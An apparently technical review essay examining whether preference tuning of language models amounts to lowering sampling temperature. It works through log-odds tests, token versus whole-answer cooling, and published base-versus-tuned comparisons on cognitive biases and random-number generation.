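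Matching entropy prompt by prompt has the same weakness. With two options, only two distributions have any given entropy below 1 bit, and they are mirror images. The matched base model's distribution is therefore either the same as the tuned model's or its reverse, so the only differences that remain are reversals. The result is also very unstable when the base rate is near one half. If the tuned rate is 0.90, a base rate of 0.51 becomes 0.90 and leaves no difference, but a base rate of 0.49 becomes 0.10 and leaves a difference of 0.80. A small change in the prompt's wording could easily shift the base rate that much.

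With three options, equal entropy does not guarantee even that. Cooling (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to T = 0.5 gives (0.658, 0.237, 0.105), with an entropy of 1.23 bits. The distribution (0.658, 0.105, 0.237) has the same entropy and the same favourite, but no temperature can produce it, because the second and third answers have swapped places. According to Mattei and Loureiro, the cooled distribution is the closest to the original in KL divergence among all distributions with the same entropy, provided that the original has a single favourite. In this example, the cooled distribution is 0.08 bits from the original and the swapped one is 0.16 bits from it. An experimenter who matches entropy should therefore report how far apart the matched distributions still are.

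*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of why models give so few different answers, draws a similar distinction between errors of order and errors of shape. Temperature changes only the shape. For tests with many possible answers, a check on order can be simple. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) takes each token that a tuned model chose and finds its rank in the base model's distribution, treating ranks below third as a significant shift. If the token was the tuned model's most likely one, any base-model rank below first rules out pure sharpening.

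A better entropy match uses one temperature for all items, chosen so that their average entropy equals the tuned model's. Each item's entropy falls steadily as T falls, so normally only one temperature gives a match. The experimenter has to calculate each item's entropy and then average the results, rather than pool the answers first. In the example with rates of 0.90 and 0.30, cooling to T = 0.25 lowers the average entropy from 0.67 to 0.10 bits, but the entropy of the pooled answers rises slightly, from 0.97 to almost 1 bit. Even when done properly, this match uses less information than the KL fit because it ignores which answers the tuned model favours.

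### The log-odds test

All of these comparisons are partial versions of the log-odds comparison described earlier. Under pure sharpening, for any two answers to any item,

tuned log odds = (1/T) × base log odds

In a plot of the tuned model's log odds against the base model's, every pair of answers would fall on one straight line through the origin with slope 1/T. A new preference for certainty would instead put the treatment items above the line.

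The table compares pure cooling with a preference that adds 1 to the log odds of the certain option.

| Base model's rate | After cooling to T = 0.5 | After adding 1 to the log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The two explanations predict nearly the same result at a base rate of 0.70, but at 0.40 they predict that the model will favour opposite answers. A test that uses only items where the base model already leans towards the biased answer may therefore be unable to distinguish them, so a good test needs items where the base model is indifferent or leans against that answer.

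To run the test on two-option items, the experimenter can fit

tuned log odds = a + b × base log odds + c × treatment

where "treatment" is 1 for treatment items and 0 for control items, and the log odds are those of the target. Pure sharpening requires a and c to be zero, and b is then 1/T. A nonzero a means that tuning made the target more or less popular everywhere, for instance because the tuned model likes smaller prizes. A positive c means that the bias-inducing element has an extra effect beyond sharpening.

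According to Mattei and Loureiro, the statistician David Cox used a slope of this kind in 1958 to check probability forecasts of yes-or-no events. A slope above 1 meant that the forecasts "show the right general pattern of variation, but do not vary enough". If tuning sharpens a base model's probabilities, then the same is true of those probabilities when they are treated as forecasts of the tuned model's answers. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature is the only linear change to the log-probabilities that can never alter the favourite. Any nonzero a or c will reverse the favourite on some possible item where the base model's probabilities are close enough to equal.

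Log odds exaggerate differences between near-certainties. Tuned rates of 0.999 and 0.9999 produce almost the same behaviour, but they differ by 2.3 on this scale, as much as rates of 0.50 and 0.91. An ordinary least-squares line can therefore fit such items at the expense of others. Minimizing KL divergence, as in the original fit, avoids the problem because it gives little weight to tiny differences in probability.

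If the base model's log odds vary with trivial changes in wording, this noise will make the fitted slope too shallow, and some of the sharpening may be mistaken for a treatment effect. Averaging each item's log odds over several wordings and both orders of the options reduces this error.

### Comparing the remainder with its sampling error

Even if sharpening explains the whole effect of tuning, the tuned model and the cooled base model will rarely have the same score on a finite set of items. To judge whether the remaining gap is more than chance, the experimenter should subtract the cooled base model's score from the tuned model's within each scenario and see how much these differences vary. Miller shows that this pairing usually gives a smaller standard error than comparing two overall averages, because different models' scores on the same questions tend to be correlated.

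Prompts that reword one scenario are not independent evidence. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the dependence between questions tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for it by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. A temperature match should also refit T on each resample, because T is an estimate. In the example with rates of 0.52 and 0.60, the predicted score falls from 0.28 to 0.21 as T rises from 0.20 to 0.33.

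Cooling can also make the estimates noisier. In Miller's example, a model's probabilities of answering correctly on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At T = 0, every probability becomes 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions and makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large. If the probabilities run from one third to 1 instead, the average score also changes, from 2/3 to 3/4. Miller therefore warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, but makes an exception for studying the model at the new temperature, which is the purpose here.

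A remainder that is not statistically significant doesn't show that the models match. Suppose the remainder is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.03. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.11, so the data are compatible with no remainder and with one larger than the base model's original score of 0.08. To conclude that sharpening is enough, the experimenter should decide beforehand what range of remainders would be negligible, then show that the whole confidence interval falls within it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes its equivalence bounds in advance for this kind of claim.

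It also tests its method on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Experimenters can check a temperature match in a similar way by lowering the base model's temperature to a known value, treating the result as a mock tuned model, and seeing whether the procedure recovers that temperature and finds no other difference. Adding a known preference to the mock model's log odds then shows how large a new preference must be for the procedure to detect it.

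### Cooling tokens and cooling whole answers

Everything so far assumes that an answer is a single token. For longer answers, "the base model at T = 0.5" can mean applying the temperature to each token in turn or to the probabilities of whole answers. In the earlier example with "I" and "Take", one opening, A, has probability 0.6 and leads to three equally likely answers, while the other, B, has probability 0.4 and leads to only one. At T = 0.5, applying the temperature to each token gives A a probability of 0.69, while applying it to whole answers gives B a probability of 0.57.

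Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, describe the difference as a power of a sum versus a sum of powers. Token cooling adds the probabilities of the three answers that begin with A, then squares the total, (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.36. Whole-answer cooling squares each probability before adding, 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.12. Answer B has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 in both cases, so token cooling favors A and whole-answer cooling favors B. Whole-answer cooling thus penalizes an opening whose probability is divided among many continuations.

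Token cooling rescales the probabilities at every step, while whole-answer cooling rescales them once, at the end. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the two agree only if the product of the step-by-step rescaling factors is the same for every possible answer. One-token answers meet this condition automatically, but longer ones generally don't. Even at T = 0, as *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) points out, token cooling need not produce the most likely whole answer. In the example, token cooling picks A first and ends up with an answer whose probability is 0.2, although the answer that begins with B has a probability of 0.4.

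Token cooling can even make whole answers *more* varied. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model in which the slightly more likely first token is followed by an almost even choice of second token, while the other first token is followed by a nearly certain one. Cooling makes the first token more predictable, but the model then faces the almost even choice more often. In their example, the entropy of the two-token answers rises from about 1.52 bits at T = 0.5 to 1.55 bits at T = 0.1, then eventually falls with further cooling. The effect is small here, but it means that several temperatures can give the same entropy, so more than one temperature may satisfy an entropy match on longer answers.

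The formula that equates preference tuning with a lower temperature applies to whole answers, so testing that theory requires whole-answer cooling. Token cooling, which is what the temperature setting in ordinary software does, is the right comparison for testing whether a user could get the tuned model's behaviour by turning down the base model's temperature.

### Numerical estimates

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number someone has just seen, even an irrelevant one. A typical bias score is the average estimate after a high anchor minus the average after a low one. Suppose the anchors are 80 and 20, and the base model repeats the anchor 40% of the time and otherwise answers 50. The averages are 62 and 38, so the score is 24. At T = 0.25, the model repeats the anchor 16% of the time and the score falls to about 10. If the model had initially repeated the anchor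 60% of the time, the same reduction in temperature would have raised the score from 36 to 50.

Cooling pulls the average towards the most likely number, so it strengthens anchoring only when that number is close to the anchor. It cannot change which number is most likely. Suppose the tuned model's most likely estimate after the high anchor is 65, part of the way from 50 to 80, and the base model's is a different number. No temperature will make 65 the base model's most likely estimate, so this partial adjustment would count as a change of order, even though the shift looks modest numerically.

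Numbers also often take more than one token. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit and gives 55% of its probability to the thirties, spread evenly from 30 to 39, and the other 45% to exactly 40. Cooling whole numbers to T = 0.5 raises the probability of 40 to 0.87, because each number in the thirties starts with only 0.055. Cooling digit by digit lowers it to 0.40, because the first digit is more likely to be 3 than 4. Grouping the estimates into tens before cooling has the same effect as cooling digit by digit. An experimenter should therefore fix the set of possible answers first and cool the probabilities of complete numbers, which is practical for a range such as 0 to 100.

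Open-ended answers are harder to match because nobody can list them all. Luo and colleagues extend their method to open questions by having the model judge, yes or no, whether its own answer is correct, although Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, criticize the method for working only with multiple-choice formats. Using that judgment matches the models' confidence in an answer, but not the distribution of answers used to compute an anchoring score.

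### Answers after written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of a final answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that lead to it. Lowering the temperature at each token can therefore change which final answer is most likely. Suppose a model begins with argument X 55% of the time and argument Y 45% of the time. X leads to the gamble 60% of the time, and Y leads to the certain $3,000 95% of the time. At T = 1, the model picks the $3,000 about 65% of the time. At T = 0.1, it begins with X about 88% of the time and then nearly always picks the gamble, so the rate for the $3,000 drops to 13%.

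In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) found a similar pattern in real models. They measured how often four models solved coding, mathematics and multiple-choice questions at 16 to 38 different temperatures, typically with 1,500 samples at each. Some questions had a success rate of zero at T = 0 but a fairly high one at a slightly higher temperature. Always choosing the most likely token led to a wrong answer on these questions, while a little randomness usually led to the right one. The study used questions with correct answers rather than bias tests, but the mechanism does not depend on correctness. A reversal between a tuned model and a token-cooled base model is therefore much weaker evidence of a new preference when the models reason in writing than when they answer with one letter.

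Whole-text cooling can't be done exactly, because nobody can list every possible chain of reasoning. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly choosing a random point in a draft, regenerating the rest, and accepting or rejecting the new version according to how probable it is. Without any training, this nearly matched the gains from reinforcement learning on a set of mathematics problems, so the choice of cooling method could decide whether a base model appears to match a tuned one. But whole-text cooling also favours short texts, as the collapse in Mittal and colleagues' sharpening experiment showed, and a base model that skips its reasoning may choose differently for that reason alone.

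A third option is to ignore the reasoning when cooling. The experimenter samples many complete answers from each model at T = 1, counts the final choices and cools those proportions. This keeps the most likely choice the same and makes the log-odds test usable again, but it needs many samples. With 100 samples, a true rate of 0.52 has a standard error of 0.05, so the estimate will fall below one half roughly a third of the time. Cooling to T = 0.05 magnifies this error, since an estimate of 0.52 becomes 0.83 and an estimate of 0.48 becomes 0.17.

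## Bias tests that compare base and tuned models

The log-odds test needs both models' answer probabilities, but most published comparisons of base and tuned models report only which answers the models chose. Those choices still allow a crude version of the control, because sharpening alone would not change a model's most probable answers or any score based on them. The best-known comparison used nearly this kind of score and found large differences, but details of the scoring make the result less conclusive than it appears.

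### Three biases in three model families

Itzhak and colleagues released *Instructed to Bias* in 2023 and published it in a journal in 2024. The models they tested are now several generations old, but later work still cites the paper as evidence that tuning can add biases. Besides the certainty effect, it covers the decoy effect and belief bias.

A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of its rivals but not the other. In one control prompt, the model chooses between a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone rated 60. The treatment adds a $438 phone, also rated 60. People who see such a decoy become more likely to choose the $350 phone, which is the target. Itzhak and colleagues used frying pans, phones, cars and real estate, and they calculated one score for cases where the target was the cheaper of the two original options and another for cases where it was the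 more expensive.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The treatment prompts use real objects. For example, one gives the premises "All diamonds are gems. Some gems are transparent things" and concludes that some diamonds are transparent, which is true but doesn't follow. The control prompts have the same logical form but use invented words such as "zint" and "thade". One score measures how much more often a model recognizes valid arguments when their conclusions are believable, and the other how much more often it recognizes invalid arguments when their conclusions are unbelievable.

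The table gives each model's scores. DaVinci, T5 and Mistral are base models. DaVinci-002, Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct had instruction tuning, and DaVinci-003 had both instruction tuning and RLHF.

| Model | Certainty | Decoy, cheaper target | Decoy, expensive target | Belief, valid | Belief, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci | 0.00 | −0.17 | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | 0.24 | −0.08 | −0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
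| DaVinci-003 | 0.67 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | 0.09 | −0.15 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.17 | 0.20 | −0.18 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

In the GPT-3 family, the certainty score rises from 0.00 to 0.24 with the instruction-tuned version and to 0.67 with the RLHF version. This is the study's only evidence about preference tuning, and it is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish exactly how the versions differ. The T5 and Mistral comparisons are easier to interpret but involve only instruction tuning. Certainty rose in both, but only Mistral's increase was statistically significant. That significance is probably overstated, because the test assumes that hundreds of prompts built from a few templates are independent.

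The decoy scores need a different baseline from the others. Itzhak and colleagues presented the options in every possible order, so a model that always picks the last option picks the target in half of the control prompts, which have two options, and in a third of the treatment prompts, which have three. Its score is 1/3 − 1/2, or −0.17, the same as for random guessing. DaVinci, which nearly always chose the last option, scored −0.15 and −0.17.

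A model that ignores the options scores −0.17 on the decoy test, while a model that takes them into account, never picks the decoy and is otherwise unaffected by it scores 0. DaVinci-003's rise from −0.15 to −0.02 with expensive targets could therefore come entirely from learning to avoid an obviously bad product, which is an improvement in judgment. In the reverse control, raising a tuned model's temperature drives most bias scores towards zero but this one towards −0.17.

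Flan-T5's score of −0.18 has another cause. The model already chose the more expensive product in nearly 100% of the control prompts, so a decoy could hardly make that choice more common. When the decoy cost even more, the model sometimes chose it instead. Itzhak and colleagues point out that this contradicts basic logic and does not match any familiar human bias.

Across the three GPT-3 versions, the models that judged more arguments correctly had higher belief scores. GPT-4, which Itzhak and colleagues could test only in its tuned form, was an exception, with 84% accuracy but lower belief scores than the two tuned GPT-3 models. With one example of the format in the prompt, it also scored lower on the certainty effect, at 0.20 compared with 0.43 for DaVinci-003.

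Other work from the same period found that tuning reduced biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites experiments by Hagendorff and colleagues in which intuitive errors common in earlier GPT models became weaker or disappeared in ChatGPT. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the bias and the model, so an explanation based on raters or on sharpening has to account for both decreases and increases in bias.

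### Why cooling would not obviously close the gap

*Instructed to Bias* counts only each model's top answer. The tuned models' answers come from greedy decoding, which is equivalent to T = 0, and the base models' are their most likely allowed answers after a correction. Neither method records the probability a model gave its answer, so a base model that gives the guaranteed $3,000 a probability of 0.51 counts the same as a tuned model that gives it 0.99.

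In effect, the comparison already uses low-temperature answers from both models, so lowering the base model's temperature further would not obviously change its score. Sharpening alone would not change the most likely answer to any prompt, so we can also calculate the minimum change that sharpening can't explain. For the certainty score to rise by 0.67, the share of treatment prompts with a new most likely answer and the share of control prompts with one must add up to at least 0.67. For Mistral, the two shares must add up to at least 0.26.

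Scores based on sampled answers could look very different. Suppose the base model scores 0.31 and the tuned model 0.29 when only the most probable answer to each prompt is counted, and that this answer always has a probability of 0.60 in the base model and 0.95 in the tuned one. Sampling at T = 1 multiplies the first score by 0.60 − 0.40 and the second by 0.95 − 0.05, which leaves 0.06 and 0.26. A researcher who sampled answers would see a fourfold increase in bias, entirely because the tuned model gives its most probable answer more consistently. *Instructed to Bias* largely avoids this problem, so its results are poor evidence for sharpening and can't show how much sharpening contributes to the bias that users see at ordinary temperatures.

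### What weakens the inference

The correction to the base models' answers complicates this argument. A base model may assign "Option 2" a high probability after "Answer:" whatever the question is. To correct for this, Itzhak and colleagues divided each answer's probability after the full question by its probability after the bare prompt "Answer:", then chose the answer with the highest ratio.

Dividing by the bare-prompt probabilities can change which answer ranks first. Suppose a base model gives options A and B probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60 after the question, and 0.30 and 0.70 after the bare prompt. The ratios are 1.33 and 0.86, so the corrected answer is A, although the model sampled at T = 0 would answer B. Lowering the temperature after the correction never changes the choice. But if an experimenter first lowers the temperature for the probabilities after the question, then divides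 by the original bare-prompt probabilities, the choice switches to B once T falls below about 0.48.

The published base scores are therefore not exactly the scores of a base model at zero temperature. In small experiments with the tuned models, Itzhak and colleagues got similar results with and without the correction. This is only partly reassuring, because the correction can decide the answer when options are nearly tied, and near-ties are usually more common in base models than in tuned ones.

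The correction also can't remove a preference for whichever option comes last, because the bare prompt contains no options. DaVinci still preferred the last option after the correction, and this alone would produce its certainty score of 0.00. The rise to 0.24 and then 0.67 therefore starts from a model that may not have been comparing the lotteries. Tuning did change which options the model preferred, but a model that starts responding to the content of the question will change many of its preferences whether or not it develops a bias towards certainty.

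Mistral is the clearest example. A few format examples raised its base model's certainty score to 0.31, compared with 0.29 for the tuned model without them. But examples also raised the tuned model's score, so a gap may remain when both models have them. The tuned model also had help from a chat template and an instruction to answer with only its choice. Still, the base model's favourites changed on many prompts without any training. When the prompt is fixed, a change of favourite rules out pure sharpening, but it doesn't show that tuning created the preference.

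### Tracing the biases to pretraining

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak and colleagues tested whether a tuned model's biases come from its base model, its instruction data or chance. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 (used for OLMo's official tuned version) and Flan (used for Flan-T5). They trained each base model on each dataset three times, which produced 12 tuned models. Between the three runs they changed only the random seed, which affects the order of the examples and the starting values of the trainable weights. To save computing time, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

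They then measured 32 biases, including the certainty effect and belief bias. The other 30 came from the benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which contains 30,000 tests set in 200 management scenarios. In an anchoring test, for example, a manager has to decide what percentage of a budget to spend on a promotion. The treatment version starts with a question about whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%.

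Itzhak and colleagues compared the tuned models' lists of scores and found that models with the same base resembled one another more than models with the same instruction data. When each list had a separate score for every scenario, the average distance between models with different bases was 7% larger than between models with the same base. When they grouped the models by dataset instead, the difference was about 3.5%. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without any labels reproduced the division by base model, with two exceptions.

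However, the groups overlapped a good deal. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, is high when each item is much closer to its own group than to the other. It was 0.066 for grouping by base model, 0.034 for grouping by dataset and 0.006 for random groups. The effect of the dataset was small but statistically significant. Six models that other developers had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.096 by base model and 0.014 by dataset. They are a useful check because Itzhak and colleagues picked OLMo and T5 partly for their opposite results on a few biases.

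Sharpening predicts this pattern. If each round of tuning only strengthens leanings the base model already has, two tuned versions of the same base should share those leanings, whatever data they were trained on. The scores for belief bias with valid arguments fit this prediction especially well. Regardless of the dataset, all six OLMo models had negative scores, from −0.06 to −0.31, and all six T5 models had positive scores, from 0.06 to 0.11.

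But a shared base model can produce shared biases in other ways. It may determine how well the tuned versions follow a long scenario, how they use a percentage scale or which phrases affect them most. It could also influence what a model learns from new data, so that tuning creates a similar *new* bias in every version of the same base. On their project page, Itzhak and colleagues describe the biases as "surfaced, not introduced, by finetuning". The clusters don't establish this, because they contain only tuned models. To test sharpening, they would need to check whether the base model's answers predict the tuned models' answers on the same prompts.

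The few base scores in the paper do not suggest such a pattern. OLMo's base model scored 0.00 on the certainty effect, 0.04 on belief bias with valid arguments and 0.00 with invalid ones. Its official tuned version scored −0.13, −0.32 and 0.53. The two changes in belief bias may have a common cause, which is a tendency to answer "invalid" more often when an argument mentions real objects. By the definitions in *Instructed to Bias*, that tendency lowers the score on valid arguments and raises it on invalid ones, even if the believability of the conclusion has no effect on the model's answers.

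Sharpening could explain changes from near zero only if the researchers sampled answers rather than taking each model's most likely one. With sampling, opposite leanings on different prompts might have cancelled out in the base model and stopped cancelling once tuning made the answers sharper. The T5 scores are the same as in *Instructed to Bias*, so they come from the most likely answers. Itzhak and colleagues do not state a temperature or decoding method for OLMo or the other thirty biases.

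The thirty management tests raise two further problems for a temperature match. In the original benchmark, Malberg and colleagues let the model reason freely and then extracted its choice with a second prompt, so sampling each token at a lower temperature could change the final answer as well as make it more consistent. Their score also divides the difference between the treatment and control answers by the larger of the two. Suppose the control answer is always 50%, and the treatment answer is 30% half the time and 70% the other half. The average answer is 50% in both versions, but the individual scores are −0.40 and 0.29, which average −0.06. A change in how much the answers vary can therefore shift the score even when the average answer stays the same.

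The repeated training runs suggest caution in interpreting any single pair of models. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16 on the certainty effect. The official model's −0.13 is within this range, so its fall below the base model's 0.00 may be due to chance variation in training. On status-quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are, the same three models scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, even though their accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed between 0.45 and 0.46. Resampling the test questions can't reveal variation between training runs. A researcher who finds a gap of 0.1 after matching temperatures would need more training runs to know whether tuning consistently produces it.

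The results of this experiment suggest that pretraining matters more than the choice of instruction data. But all of the new models had only instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't test whether raters pass on their biases through preference tuning.

### Changing only the temperature

Another group of studies keeps the model fixed and changes its temperature. The largest, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), tested 45 models on eight biases and collected about 2.9 million responses. It ran 20 of the models at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8. Its main measure, bias resistance, is the share of unbiased responses.

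After adjusting for differences between models, Knipper and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of temperature on only one of the eight biases, confirmation bias. Resistance to it was lower at higher temperatures (p = 0.001). If the coefficient of −0.058 is per unit of temperature, going from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered resistance by about 0.035. The p-values for the other seven biases ranged from 0.10 to 0.98.

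The result for confirmation bias matches the expected effect of temperature. The models resisted this bias in roughly 87–90% of responses on average, a higher rate than for any other bias in the study. When nearly all answers are unbiased, the extra randomness from a higher temperature mostly turns unbiased answers into biased ones.

Temperature could still have changed the answers behind the other results, because an average over many scenarios can stay the same while the rate in each one changes a lot. If a model gives the biased answer 30% of the time in one scenario and 70% in another, cooling it from T = 1 to T = 0.2 changes these rates to about 1% and 99%, but the average remains 50%. Tuned models' answers may also vary too little after tuning for temperature to matter much. A model that picks an answer 99% of the time at T = 1 picks it 99.7% of the time at T = 0.8 and practically always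 at T = 0.2. A base model that picks it 60% of the time at T = 1 would pick it 62% and 88% of the time at those lower temperatures. Knipper and colleagues did not compare base models with their tuned versions, so we can't infer from their small effects how much cooling would change a base model's bias.

Smaller studies of social bias and simple preferences find similar results in tuned models. In *FAIRGAMER* (2025), which tests for social bias in video-game characters, raising DeepSeek-V3.2's temperature from 0 to 1 changed its fairness score by at most about 5%. *B-score* (2025) reports that GPT-4o still favoured the number 7 and Joe Biden at T = 1.5, though it gave other answers more often than at T = 0. This is unsurprising, because a model that chooses 7 with a probability of 0.90 at T = 1, and the other nine digits equally often, would still choose 7 with a probability of about 0.68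 at T = 1.5.

*DIF* (2025), a benchmark for implicit bias, reports more erratic results. Changing the temperature added considerable noise to the scores, with no clear pattern across models. This may be partly due to how the researchers chose the final answer. They sampled three responses to each question and took the most common one, which also sharpens the distribution. With two options, an answer with a probability of 0.60 wins the majority of three samples 65% of the time, about as often as a single sample would produce it at T = 0.66. The effective temperature of the scored answer therefore differs from the temperature setting.

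Temperature can also change what a model writes before it chooses. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a language model acts as a shopper choosing between brands, and the researchers record both its choice and the probability it assigns to each brand when it chooses. Temperature does not directly alter these probabilities, but it affects every earlier token, and the probabilities depend on that earlier text, so a temperature other than 1 can shift even their average. In tests with free-text answers, such as those by Knipper and colleagues, a temperature sweep can change both how consistent a model's answers are and the reasoning it writes before them at the same time.

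The choice of measure can also make consistency and bias appear linked. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) measures how information about an earlier evaluation, including its score, changes the ratings given by eight models acting as judges. It reports both the raw shift in ratings and a standardized effect, which is the shift divided by the spread of the ratings. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the largest raw shift, −0.706, but Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4.1 had the largest standardized effects, −0.71 and −0.67. If random sampling contributes to the spread, lowering a model's temperature will increase its standardized effect even when the average shift stays the same. A comparison of base and tuned models should therefore report the raw shift as well.

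Many recent studies do not vary the temperature. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) uses T = 0 for all eight of its models, and *CogBias* (2026) uses greedy decoding in every experiment with generated text. Decoding at T = 0 makes the results easy to reproduce and prevents simple sharpening from changing one-token answers, but it discards the information about consistency needed to match temperatures.

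### Whether anyone has run the full control

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have lowered a base model's sampling temperature to match its tuned version and then remeasured standard cognitive biases. The closest studies cover other subjects or omit the matching.

*Measuring Preferences and Biases in Large Language Models* has more of the elements of a temperature-matched comparison than any other work. It measures the gap between the probabilities that a model gives to an attribute for men and for women, in both base and instruction-tuned versions of several models, at five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. A researcher can use these data to check whether the tuned model's gap at T = 1 falls outside the base model's range across those temperatures. If it does, none of the tested temperatures explains the difference, although a lower one might. However, the paper tests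 both versions at the same temperatures instead of finding the one at which they match, and it measures gender associations rather than a bias in judgment such as the certainty effect.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) did match a base model with a tuned one, but on mathematics. It ran the base model at T = 0.6 and raised the temperature of a version trained by reinforcement learning until the two had about the same entropy. This reverses the control discussed here, which adjusts the base model's temperature, and it measures correct answers instead of biased ones.

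Someone could run the missing experiment with existing materials. Itzhak and colleagues scored the base models from the probabilities of a fixed list of answers, and applying a temperature to these takes almost no computing. The main new step would be to record the same probabilities for the tuned models instead of only their greedy answers. Their released code supports the Mistral and T5 models and generates the decoy and certainty prompts. For belief bias, it provides a recreation of the original data, so new scores on that test would not be directly comparable with the published ones.

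## Tests of randomness and variety, including those that match entropy

Researchers have tried the reverse control, which raises the tuned model's temperature, on a simpler task than a bias test, asking models for random numbers. Every number should be equally likely, so a number that a model picks too often is easy to spot. Related tests cover games, poems, stories and confidence in factual answers.

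### Random integers

West and Potts compared the base model Llama 3.1, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions. Three came from successive stages of Tülu 3, an open training recipe that applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's Instruct model. Each model gave 1,500 valid answers to a request for a random integer from 0 to 10.

On a chi-square measure, the tuned models were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform as the base model. Of the four tuned models, the SFT model was the closest to uniform and Meta's was the furthest. In every case, the 70-billion-parameter version was further from uniform than the smaller one.

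Sharpening could explain much of the tuned models' unevenness, because the base models already favoured 7. Suppose a base model at T = 1 gives 7 a probability of 0.15 and each of the other ten integers 0.085. The probability of 7 rises to 0.49 at T = 0.25 and to 0.70 at T = 0.18.

Results differ for larger ranges. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) calculated the exact probability of every integer instead of sampling answers, by multiplying the probabilities of the integer's tokens by the probability that the model then stops. The table shows six of the 15 pairs of base and tuned models, for integers from 1 to 30. Distance here is total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution uniform. Its maximum for 30 integers is 0.967.

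| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

All 15 tuned models gave less uniform answers than their base models, but 12 also had a different most likely answer, which sharpening alone can't cause. Many of these changes are weak evidence, though, because the base model's top answer was barely more likely than the others. The base Llama 3.1 8B's top answer, 25, had a probability of only 0.045, compared with 0.033 for a uniform choice. Ansari also had to prompt the two kinds of model differently, with two worked examples for the base models and a chat template for the tuned ones, and a change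 of prompt could easily reorder answers that are nearly tied.

The result for Qwen3 1.7B is harder to explain by sharpening. Its base model gave 17 a probability of 0.178, more than five times the uniform value. The tuned model gave 15 a probability of 0.993 and almost never chose 17. Both numbers start with 1, so lowering the temperature at each digit would not plausibly swap them either. Something other than sharpening happened to this model, although the prompt may have contributed.

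Ansari argues that tuning strengthened the models' tendency to avoid endpoints and introduced a tendency to avoid round numbers. The base models already returned endpoints, such as 1 and 30, only 0.30 to 0.60 times as often as the average number in between, and the tuned models almost never returned them. For the range up to 30, the typical base model gave multiples of 10 close to their uniform share of the probability (1.12 times), while the typical tuned model gave them only 0.06 times that share.

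The second finding is less secure than it looks, because a model that gives 17 a probability of 0.98 leaves almost nothing for any other integer, round or not. This range has only two multiples of 10 between its endpoints, so if each tuned model had collapsed onto an arbitrary integer, most would have missed both, and the typical share on multiples of 10 would still have been near zero. The range up to 100 has nine such multiples, but the same problem applies to models that put nearly all their probability on one number. A better test would remove each model's most probable number before measuring the share, as Ansari did when comparing odd and even numbers. After that correction, the tuned models' bias toward odd numbers was consistent only in the range up to 100, where 27 of 33 test conditions showed it.

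Ansari ran many of the calculations on two computers that used different number formats. The most likely integer matched in 97.8% of comparisons at T = 0.8 and 93.2% at T = 0.1. When two answers are almost tied, rounding determines which one ranks first, and a low temperature then gives that answer nearly all the probability. A bias score from a base model at a low temperature may therefore differ between machines.

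### Repeats, games and poems

West and Potts also asked each model for ten random integers in one reply. With eleven possible integers, ten random draws include about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The base models behaved much like the random process, most often producing three repeats, while every tuned model most often produced none.

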